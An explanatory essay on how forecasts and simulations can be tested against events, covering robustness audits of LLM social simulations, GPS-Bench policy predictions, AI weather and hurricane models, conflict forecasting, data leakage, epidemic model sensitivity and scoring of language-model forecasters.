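*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a check that needs no real-world data. A robustness audit is a multiverse analysis for simulations, in which researchers rerun a simulation with reasonable changes to its design and record which conclusions still hold. Some changes affect the set-up, such as the language model, what agents remember, who meets whom and the population size. Others affect only how the same information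 is presented, such as its wording, order or layout.

Ye and colleagues tried this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The agents played ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version 30 times.

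The researchers gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its own payoff, but wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. Changing the layout moved cooperation by about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation. Changing the format of the game history shown to agents usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

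Two researchers, one using only the paragraph and the other only the list, could have published opposite findings about cooperation among self-interested people. Neither could have guessed which formatting choice would change the result, because the format of the memory seems as likely to matter as the format of the persona.

In the audit's second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network for 15 rounds. In one version, 46% of interactions were between agents on the same side. Giving agents slightly more like-minded neighbours at the start raised this to 54%, making same-side interactions the majority. Showing agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised the figure from 54% to 57%. Changing how far back agents remembered had no significant effect.

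Ye and colleagues are right to interpret the two sets of results differently. Who knows whom is a fact about a society, so a good simulation's results should depend on it. A researcher who finds that they do should measure the real network or limit the claim to networks like the simulated one. The layout of a persona doesn't describe anything in the society, so a conclusion that depends on it is an artefact of the program.

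Ye and colleagues want a light audit for a simulation used only to suggest a hypothesis, a stricter one if it is used to explain why something happens, and the strictest if it is used to evaluate a policy. A simulation must pass the audit to support a policy claim, but passing is far from sufficient. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave nearly the same cooperation rate whatever the layout, but that rate could still be very different from the rate among people.

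### GPS-Bench: predictions compared with the record

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) cite the 15 studies that stopped at subjective assessment. They set out instead to score simulations against what happened. They collected 1,233 AI policy measures, including laws, bills and regulations, each with its official text. The simulated actors are institutions and groups, such as regulators, chipmakers, courts and consumers. Their personas draw on dated records of their past actions, including votes, company filings and lobbying disclosures. The test cases date from 2024 or later, and for the main results people, not language models, labelled the outcomes or took them from official records.

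One task is to predict whether a measure passes. Ordinary accuracy would be useless here. Of 558 AI-related bills in the US federal records that Le and colleagues checked, 14 became law, so a program that always answers "fail" is right 97% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers among measures that passed and the share among measures that failed, so the same program scores 0.50.

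| Information given | Predictor | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only | Statistical rule, no language model | 0.86 |
| Name and summary | GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 0.80 |
| Name, summary and earlier events | GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 0.89 |
| Title only, US bills only | GPT-3.5 | 0.55 |
| Title only, US bills only | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 |
| Title only, US bills only | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.51 |

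(The paper doesn't name the model next to the 0.80 and 0.89. It attributes them to the model whose training ended before the test period, which elsewhere is this version of GPT-3.5.)

The language model's 0.80 is lower than the 0.86 scored by a rule that looks only at where a measure comes from, which does well because failures cluster in particular jurisdictions. The model beats that rule only when it also has a list of the events leading up to the measure, and then by three points. Those events plausibly help, since a scandal or an earlier bill can be a sign of political pressure. It is harder to know whether they help distinguish one American bill from another, which would be more useful to somebody following a particular bill in Congress.

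The last three rows come closer to that question, though they cover a different set of 329 bills. The models there had only the bills' titles and did little better than guessing. The summaries were left out because Le and colleagues found that most of those for US bills still gave away the outcome, even after they had removed phrases such as "signed into law". This makes the 0.80 and the 0.89 doubtful as well. A version that added the output of simulated actors scored 0.96, but Le and colleagues mark that score as contaminated.

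### One prediction or many agents?

GPS-Bench also tests the basic idea behind simulating a society, that simulating actors separately adds something. A language model has to say whether a measure helps or harms each actor it affects. In the joint version, the model sees the measure and all the actors, and labels them all at once. In the separate version, it plays one actor at a time and answers only for that actor. In the third version, each actor also sees the others' answers and may revise its own.

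The scoring measure, macro-F1, penalises both missed and false labels and weights winners and losers equally. A perfect set of labels scores 1, and giving every actor the more common label scores 0.39.

| Model | One joint prediction | Separate agents | Agents after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

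Splitting the task among agents made all three models worse. Le and colleagues attribute this to gains and losses being relative. A rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers, regulators and courts. A model that sees the whole list of actors can work this out, but a model playing a single actor can't compare them. When the researchers asked whether a measure affected their role at all, the agents also answered yes far too often. The record supports a yes for about 5 of the 34 roles.

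Three rounds of messages between agents brought the score to 0.70, so conversation may recover part of the loss. The paper doesn't name the model used for that figure, and its other experiments are less encouraging. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B on 20 measures, the agents scored 0.735 without communicating. The score fell to 0.65 when they tried to win allies and to 0.69 when they broadcast to everyone, and it stayed at 0.73 when they debated as opponents. These results don't suggest that a ministry would get a better forecast by letting simulated stakeholders talk to each other.

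Le and colleagues further trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on labelled cases from before 2024, which raised its score for separate actors from 0.604 to 0.716. The 0.716 can't be compared with the 0.77 in the table because the test cases differ, but the gain suggests that training on past records helps more than elaborate role-play. Richer written personas improved the scores of GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-72B but sharply lowered DeepSeek-V3's.

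Agents did worst at predicting what actors would do. Le and colleagues compiled 2,466 pairs of an actor and a measure, and in 1,265 of them the real actor took no public action. Predicting that every actor complies scored 0.12 on a similar scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-72B scored highest, at 0.25, when given each actor's full track record. When the researchers gave it an actor's record on only ten earlier measures, it identified about 1% of the cases in which the actor stayed silent. DeepSeek-V3 identified 60% of them but predicted the actions less well. A simulated society in which every company and agency responds to every measure would mislead a minister about how much opposition to expect.

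### Coalitions that depend on the instructions

Le and colleagues defend agents for a different reason. A joint prediction gives only labels, while a simulation also shows who lobbies whom and which alliances form. They simulated 13 actors responding to the American export controls on advanced chips of October 2022. The agents formed 77 coalitions, and none joined an American actor with a Chinese one. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors.

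An analyst who saw only the first version might wrongly report that cooperation across the divide is unrealistic. Le and colleagues instead attribute the contrast to the instruction. A robustness audit should catch this kind of dependence on the instruction.

In another example, the simulated NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed working with the other on a US pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. NVIDIA did commit $30 million to the pilot and Microsoft $20 million, but the record contains no deal between them. They were among six firms that made separate commitments, so the simulation was right about who took part but wrong about how they were connected. The pilot dates from 2024, and the Qwen models' training text runs into that year, so it may have included the names of the participants.

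### The 68 predictions still waiting

Le and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an old model for a paper published in September 2026, because its training text is supposed to end in September 2021, well before the test cases. When questioned directly, it still recovered four of six outcomes from 2023 or later, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered all six. Using the older model therefore sacrificed a great deal of ability without guaranteeing that the model didn't already know the outcomes. Today's models might score higher than anything in the tables, but on past measures nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from memory.

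Predictions made before the outcome avoid the problem. Le and colleagues have stored 68 dated predictions about pending measures and will score them after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027. This is a much better design, but if these measures succeed as rarely as the 558 federal bills did, only one or two of the 68 will pass. That would be too few to tell us much about whether the system can identify measures that pass, so the score would mainly show how often it wrongly predicts success.

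### Planning for an emergency with 13,000 agents

Officials have already used a simulation of this kind without relying on it for such definite predictions. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe working for a year with a university's emergency preparedness team. Over several versions, they built a simulation of 13,000 agents that move around and communicate at a large gathering during different emergencies. The work influenced the university's volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans.

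The researchers recommend starting with scenarios that the planners can verify, and building trust from there. They also used early, imperfect simulations to draw out knowledge that the planners had never written down. For example, a planner who sees simulated visitors leaving through a gate that staff always lock will point out the error, and the locked gate then goes into the model and the plan.

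Planners can judge from experience whether a simulated crowd behaves sensibly on an ordinary day, but their experience is a much weaker guide to a serious emergency, which is what the simulation is for. The changes to training and procedures are evidence that the team found the work useful, not that 13,000 frightened people would move as the agents did. Testing that would require comparing the simulation with a drill or a real evacuation. The planners also helped shape the model, so their approval isn't an independent check.

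### Will people read exploration as a forecast?

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that language-model simulations may be most useful early in research, for trying out ideas. On this view, demanding accurate predictions is a mistake. A simulation is useful if it turns up a possibility nobody had considered, which researchers can then test by other methods. The emergency project is a good example of this use, and GPS-Bench gives no reason to prefer forecasting.

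Officials and journalists may read the results as forecasts anyway, as Axios did when it reported Aaru's simulated percentages as "findings". Ye and colleagues give this risk as a reason to demand the strictest audits of policy simulations.

Researchers also blur the line between scenario estimates and predictions. An appendix to GPS-Bench describes an earlier system in which language models played politicians, voters and companies. The system gave a strict licence for training advanced AI models an 8% chance of adoption in normal times and an 82% chance after an attack on the power grid. Le and colleagues state that these are scenario estimates, not empirical predictions, yet the same appendix says the system "predicts only 11%" for a compulsory levy to retrain workers. If researchers slip into the language of forecasting, a busy minister probably will too, and a caption won't prevent it.

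The objection is therefore correct about how people read numbers, but researchers can still use simulations to explore what might happen if they leave the numbers out. A list of ways an evacuation might go wrong is harder to mistake for a forecast than an 82% chance, and people can check each item on it. If the simulation shows a crush at the north gate, staff can measure the gate and time people walking through it, so a false alarm would waste only an afternoon.

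A simulation that shows no crush is more dangerous than one that does, because nobody goes to look. If the university removes a marshal from the gate as a result, it has relied on a forecast, whatever the researchers called it. A ministry that simulates two versions of a grant and picks the one that does better has also relied on a forecast of what each version would do, even if the simulation gave no percentages. Officials can tell whether they are using a simulation as a forecast by asking whether the opposite result would have changed their decision without any further check. If so, they need the same evidence as for any other forecast.

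## Can AI models of weather, conflict and epidemics be tested against events?

Officials who use a model's output as a forecast need to know how often its earlier forecasts came true, which can take anywhere from a day to decades to find out. A weather service can check a one-day forecast the next day. Researchers who forecast conflict can count deaths every month, but few new wars start in any year, so they have few chances to test forecasts of new wars. Decades can pass between pandemics. Officials can't check a forecast for 2060 until long after they have made decisions based on it.

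### Scoring an AI weather model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs two kinds of model side by side. Its physics-based model, the IFS, divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. Its AI model, the AIFS, was trained on past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes. It starts with an estimate of the current weather, predicts the weather six hours later, and then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one.

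Most of the training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics model. ECMWF trained the version in use since May 2026 on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, then refined it on operational data for 2018 to 2024. Leakage is not a problem in daily use, because the model issues each forecast before the weather happens.

ECMWF scores the forecasts against its own later estimate of the weather, and also against readings from weather balloons and ground stations, as ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* describes. Many of the forecasts are ensembles, or sets of forecasts that vary slightly to show how uncertain the weather is. A common score for an ensemble is

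score = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between the forecasts.

Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasts give 28°C and 32°C, and the temperature reaches 33°C. Their average distance from the outcome is 3. The average distance between forecasts, counting each one's zero distance from itself, is 2. Half of that is subtracted from the first average, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2. Two identical forecasts of 30°C would score 3, and forecasts of 20°C and 40°C would score 5. An ensemble can therefore score better by including a range of outcomes, but it scores worse if the range is too wide.

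*Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that the AI model's errors were typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's for most variables. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to gaining half a day to a day of warning. It also located tropical cyclones much more accurately, but underestimated their strength. ECMWF evaluated its own models, though the daily scores are public. The AI model uses a coarser grid, with cells of 31 km instead of 9 km, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics model indispensable for fine detail.

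Hurricane forecasts offer a check by an organisation that didn't build the AI model. The US National Hurricane Center compares each forecast with a baseline that knows only the storm's recent behaviour and how past storms moved. Its measure of skill is

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error.

The center's official Atlantic forecasts in 2025 had 72% skill at 48 hours, meaning they missed a storm's position by 28 miles for every 100 miles the baseline missed by. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that Google DeepMind's model did slightly better than these forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The comparison leaves out the season's first two storms because the AI model was not yet available.

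Preliminary figures for 2026, up to 6 September, are more impressive. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's position errors five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. The two were about equal on wind strength. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model had predicted strength less accurately than the simple baseline. ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third of its previous size when applied to the 2025 storms. The developers already knew how those storms had turned out, so the next season will be a better test.

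Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast shifts between updates, which matters in an evacuation. DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, were the most accurate, but they jumped back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east. An official who has to close roads may reasonably accept a slightly larger average error to avoid reversing the decision every six hours.

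### Weather outside the training data

AI models have many ordinary hot days to learn from, but no example of a temperature that has never occurred. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested what happens then. For each place and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then looked for later weather that broke these records. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land. (One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells, so there were far fewer separate events.)

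Over the whole year, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, and all of them forecast wind better. But on record-breaking events, HRES beat every AI model at nearly every forecast length. The AI models usually forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew with the size of the break from the previous record. That is a serious weakness in a warming climate, where new heat records are common.

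The way developers trained these models partly explains this. Suppose the evidence gives an equal chance of 30°C and 40°C tomorrow, and the local record is 38°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error will forecast the average, 35°C, which is below the record. A physics model produces one possible version of tomorrow, so it will forecast 40°C about half the time. It will catch more records, but also forecast some that don't happen.

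Testing only on days when a record was broken misses false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster who predicts a disaster every day will do well on the days when one occurs. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on days when the forecast itself broke the record, and HRES still performed better.

A later paper that Zhang also co-wrote complicates the result. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on records set in 2022. The table converts the paper's rates for heat into numbers per 100 records that occurred, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

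| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught about twice as many heat records as Aurora, but raised nine times as many false alarms. On these counts, HRES is the better choice if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora is better if it does less. A city deciding whether to open a cool room for elderly people would probably prefer HRES, because opening one is cheap and may save lives. A power station's operator might prefer Aurora, because closing the station is expensive.

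Researchers make a similar choice when they pick a score, often without stating it. HRES beats all three AI models on a score that counts only the days when records were set. At longer forecast lengths, all three beat HRES on a score that also counts false alarms, but this score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equivalent miss, while most emergency planners want misses to be penalised more. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same information about coming records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. They differed mainly in how readily they forecast a record. A weather service using Aurora could therefore catch more records by issuing a warning whenever the forecast comes close to the existing record.

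An ensemble avoids much of the problem, because some of its forecasts can exceed the record while others stay below. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for the other AI model. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

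This is good evidence that the weakness on heat records mainly affects AI models that give a single averaged forecast. But it covers only heat in one year, and the test measured records against 1979–2017, so a model trained on later years may already have learned from some higher temperatures.

An event can also be new to one region but similar to past events elsewhere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was about twice the region's highest amount in the training data. Two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead, probably because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. By contrast, a model trained on data without any strong tropical cyclones struggled to predict the strongest ones.

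The review also shows that even weather forecasts can't be checked against a perfect record. Some studies compare AI forecasts with ERA5, the same reconstruction of past weather that the models were trained on. Messori and colleagues cite cases in which an AI model's advantage disappeared when researchers used readings from weather stations instead. They recommend checking forecasts against observations that are independent of every model in the comparison.

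### Forecasting deaths in armed conflict

Conflict forecasters have far fewer outcomes to learn from. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, publishes monthly forecasts of conflict deaths for countries and for small squares on a map. The data form a table with one row per country per month. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) reports that the version VIEWS gave to outside teams has 123 columns on past conflict, politics, the economy, population and the environment, and runs from January 1990 to June 2024.

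To forecast deaths three months ahead, an algorithm learns from past records that pair each month's data with the deaths three months later. It then applies what it learned to the latest month's data. The system forecasts other periods the same way, using a different gap, and combines the forecasts of several models into one.

Conflict models need to be compared with simple baselines because wars tend to continue, so recent death counts alone can predict the next ones well. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a forecasting competition whose baselines included one that predicts no deaths anywhere, one that repeats the last known number, and one that treats the past 12 months in a country as the range of what might happen next. None of these uses political or economic information, so a complicated model that can't beat them has learned nothing useful from its additional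 data.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, and that happened in 7. The paper's own model, ShapeFinder, predicted it in 8. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. ShapeFinder's developers chose this example, and it covers only one border over six months, so it is weak evidence of which system is better overall. But it shows why any forecast map should be shown beside a map of the previous year's deaths.

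New wars are harder to forecast than continuing ones, and more important. Suppose 10 of 160 countries are at war, one of these wars ends, and one new war begins. A forecast of "same as last year" will be right for 158 countries, or about 99%, but will miss both changes. A government that wants to prevent wars therefore needs a separate accuracy score for countries at peace. In almost all of these countries, the most useful variable, recent deaths, is zero. Many other variables, such as income and population, change too slowly to show why a war would start this month rather than two years later.

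Hunger warnings are also hard to test against events. Humanitarian agencies often forecast a phase on a five-step scale that ends in famine. Analysts assign the actual phase from surveys, prices and health data, so the recorded outcome is partly a judgement, and it is least certain where fighting keeps surveyors out. A good warning can also look like a false alarm because it brought food in time, so evaluators should record what aid arrived after each warning.

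### The civil-war models that only seemed better

In the 2010s, several political scientists reported that machine learning could predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of facts about a country into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, searched for papers on civil-war prediction and re-examined their data and code. All four papers that claimed a clear advantage for machine learning had leakage, and all four had appeared in leading political science journals.

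Three of the errors involved missing data. Researchers often don't know a poor country's income in a given year, so they impute it, meaning they estimate it from the other columns. One paper did this for the training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in.

This can leak the answer. For example, the test data might include a country at war whose income is missing. Because countries at war in the data tend to be poor, the imputation program uses the war to fill in a low income. The forecasting model then uses that low income to "predict" the war. In a real forecast, nobody would know about the war yet, so it couldn't be used to estimate income.

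The fourth paper's model had nearly perfect accuracy because its data included columns that were close substitutes for the outcome, like the leaving date in the school dropout data.

When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the comparisons, the machine-learning models no longer did substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four cases. Each paper's main finding had come from the leakage.

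Finding these mistakes required the data and code, because they weren't visible in the text of the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews from 17 fields, including medicine and computer security, in which other researchers had found leakage and related errors affecting 329 papers. They propose that researchers complete a form explaining why each column of data would be available at the time of a real forecast and how they kept the test data separate.

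The correction concerned four older papers, and current systems have more detailed data, so machine learning may still help to forecast war. Even so, the correction gives a ministry reason to be suspicious when a complicated model does far better than a simple one on past wars. Forecasts published before the period they cover, such as those from VIEWS, are much harder to contaminate this way.

### When most alarms are false

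Even an honest test can give a misleading score if crises are rare. Imagine that a crisis occurs in 2% of country-months (one country observed for one month). A warning system catches 90% of crises and correctly gives no alarm in 95% of quiet months. Over 10,000 country-months, the results are:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
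| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are true, or about 27%. The system is right in 180 + 9,310 = 9,490 of the 10,000 cases, an accuracy of 94.9%. A program that always predicts "no crisis" has an accuracy of 98%, though it never warns anybody. Accuracy is therefore useless for comparing the two, as it was for judging predictions of which American bills become law.

The system is still informative. An alarm raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 2% to 27%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. An agency that watches 50 countries for a year would get about 40 alarms, of which 11 are true, and miss one crisis. If each alarm leads to a phone call to the local office, the system is well worth using. If each alarm leads to evacuating the staff, the agency will evacuate 29 times unnecessarily and may start to ignore the alarms.

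The agency might instead care only about new crises in stable countries, which occur in 0.2% of country-months. If the system catches the same share of these crises and has the same rate of false alarms, its advertised figures of 90% and 95% will still hold, but only about 3.5% of its alarms will be true. Anyone buying a warning system should therefore ask how many alarms it will raise in the countries they watch, and how many of those are likely to be true.

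### Varying the inputs of CovidSim

Researchers can check some epidemic estimates quickly. They can compare a forecast of next week's deaths with the actual count, and they could compare Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from internet searches, with doctors' reports. But once a government imposes a lockdown, nobody can observe how many people would have died without it.

Sensitivity analysis lets researchers examine such a model without waiting for an outcome. They change its inputs within plausible limits and record how much the output changes. Small changes matter in epidemic models because cases multiply. If each round of infection produces 1.2 times as many cases as the last, there will be about 6 times as many after ten rounds. Raising that input by 8%, to 1.3, more than doubles the result to almost 14 times as many.

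CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London, helped shape British policy in spring 2020. It simulated people in their homes, schools and workplaces, and estimated how closing schools or isolating patients would affect deaths. Edeling and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, reran the model many times, changing several inputs at once because the effect of one can depend on another.

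Of the model's 940 inputs, 19 had the most influence. Three of these caused most of the variation in its predictions: how long it takes an infected person to become infectious, how soon patients isolate, and how much social distancing reduces contact. The model magnified uncertainty in its inputs up to about threefold. If the inputs typically differ from their average by 10%, predicted deaths can typically differ from their average by about 30%, which a minister could not tell from a single curve.

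Edeling and colleagues also compared the model's results with recorded deaths and found a poor fit, even after allowing for uncertain inputs. Some of the error must therefore have come from the model's structure or its assumptions about what the government would do. Varying the 19 inputs alone would not have revealed this.

Matching recorded deaths would not have shown that a model was right either. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) varied four assumptions in another Covid model. Several scenarios produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care patients but very different numbers of people infected and immune. As with the two lockdown models described earlier, past deaths can't show which scenario to trust when restrictions end. People's reactions add more uncertainty. In the model used in *Inherently high uncertainty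 in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021), a small change in behaviour delayed the peak by up to 50%.

One response is to use simpler models. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that adding inputs for how people transmit the disease offers policymakers little, because reasonable choices for those inputs changed the forecast more than switching to a basic model without them did. This is persuasive for estimating roughly how large an outbreak might become, but less so for deciding whether to close schools, since a model that doesn't include schools can't show what closing them would do.

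Weather forecasters, unlike epidemic modellers, can test their estimates of uncertainty as well as their predictions. Wessel and colleagues compared a year of forecasts from around the world with actual outcomes and found that ECMWF's physics ensemble varied too little. In short forecasts, its spread was only about 65–70% of that needed to match its actual errors. Edeling and colleagues had data from only one British epidemic, which is not enough to determine whether a range of predictions is too narrow.

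### Why these tests don't reach decades ahead

A good short-term record is weak evidence about the distant future, even for weather. Haiden and Chevallier report that forecasts three to four weeks ahead show no clear improvement comparable to the gains in shorter forecasts, and that seasonal forecasts had only modest skill in 2025. Forecasters know this because they score each forecast length separately. Models that predict migration or conflict in 2060 have no scores for forecasts that far ahead.

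Historical data can test short-range conflict forecasts much better than long-range ones. The VIEWS table covers 414 months, so researchers can test a one-month forecast hundreds of times. But it has room for only one 30-year period without overlap, and the people building the model already know how that period ended. Even if they don't include the outcome among the model's inputs, they can choose inputs that happen to explain it.

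The future may also fall outside the range of the data, as record heat did for the weather models. This is partly less of a problem for climate models because the physics of heat will be the same in 2060. No similar law determines how governments or families will behave, and Lucas showed that their behaviour changes when policy does. A language model's forecasts for 2060 also have few outcomes to be tested against, however well it forecasts next month's news.

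Sensitivity analysis still works on a long-range model because it doesn't require observed outcomes. If changing the inputs within a reasonable range reverses the advice, an official should not rely on it. Even if the advice stays the same, it may depend on an assumption that nobody thought to vary. The developers can also state what their model implies for the next two or five years. Errors in those early forecasts would be a good reason to distrust the model's forecast for 2060, but early accuracy would not establish that the later forecast is right.

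## How can a language model's forecasts be tested?

Testers can't yet score a language model's forecast for 2060, but they can score its forecasts of events weeks or months away. They can write hundreds of questions about elections, prices and wars, record the model's probabilities, and score them once the outcomes are known. Governments have started to use these forecasting systems. Mantic, a British start-up that builds one, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

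### From a question to a probability

Most of these forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that manages the research. The program needs a question precise enough that nobody can dispute the answer later. "Will the peace talks succeed?" is too vague, while "Will both governments sign a ceasefire by 30 June?" can be scored. The program then works roughly as follows:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones and searches for news and data on each.
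2. It discards pages that are out of date or irrelevant and summarises the rest.
3. It gives a language model the question, the rules for settling it, the summary and today's date, and the model writes some reasoning and a probability.
4. It repeats the third step several times, often with models from different companies.
5. It combines the estimates into one probability.

Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, publishes the prompt that its own bots use for the third step. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each possible answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

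The method used to combine estimates can noticeably change the answer. If five runs give 55%, 60%, 62%, 70% and 90%, the mean is about 67%, but the median is 62% because the one high estimate hardly affects it. Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a system built by the company Cassi AI, in which another language model reads the reasoning behind the separate estimates and produces the final figure.

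Groups of human forecasters often benefit from a further step that pushes their average away from 50%. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, uses the formula

adjusted probability = p^1.5 ÷ (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5),

which turns 70% into 78%. This makes sense for people who know different things. If each of them arrives at 70% separately, their combined evidence is stronger than anyone's own. Five runs of one model that have read the same news don't have separate evidence, so the same adjustment could easily make them overconfident.

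For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with sensible reasons. That forecast can't be scored for 14 years, although the system presents it the same way as one that can be scored next month.

### Scoring three forecasts

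The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better.

| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank raise its interest rate by December? | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Will both governments sign a ceasefire by 30 June? | 30% | Yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
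| Will the bill pass this session? | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The Brier score is (0.04 + 0.49 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.18. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.25, which is worse. Even a forecaster who knows the exact chances therefore won't score zero. A score also depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score close to zero by predicting that stable governments will survive the week, so two forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions.

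### Past questions and the model's memory

Thousands of old questions already have answers, which makes them useful for testing, but a model may have learned those answers in training. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the direction of share prices. On average, the models' scores were 147% higher for dates before their training cutoffs than for later ones. Differences between the two periods could explain some of this gap, but it is far too large to take the earlier scores at face value.

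Search is another source of leakage. A tester can tell the program to use only pages from before a certain date, but websites update old articles and search engines get dates wrong. Tan and colleagues had 47 specialists check 500 tasks and found that the search had let in later information in 43 of them. They then required two language models to agree on when each item had become public, which cut the number of tasks with leaks to 8. The dates were still wrong in about a fifth of the tasks, though most of those errors leaked nothing.

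Several papers have claimed that language models beat the best human forecasters on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of such results, considers these claims inconclusive because of leakage, meaning that the models may have had access to information about the answers.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A simple solution would be to tell the model to ignore what it knows about events after a given date. For example, a tester could ask about the 2024 American election and tell the model to use only what people knew before January 2023. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether this works, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these questions, 276 were settled after all of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest before all of them. If the instruction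 worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. Governments also most want forecasts of these events.

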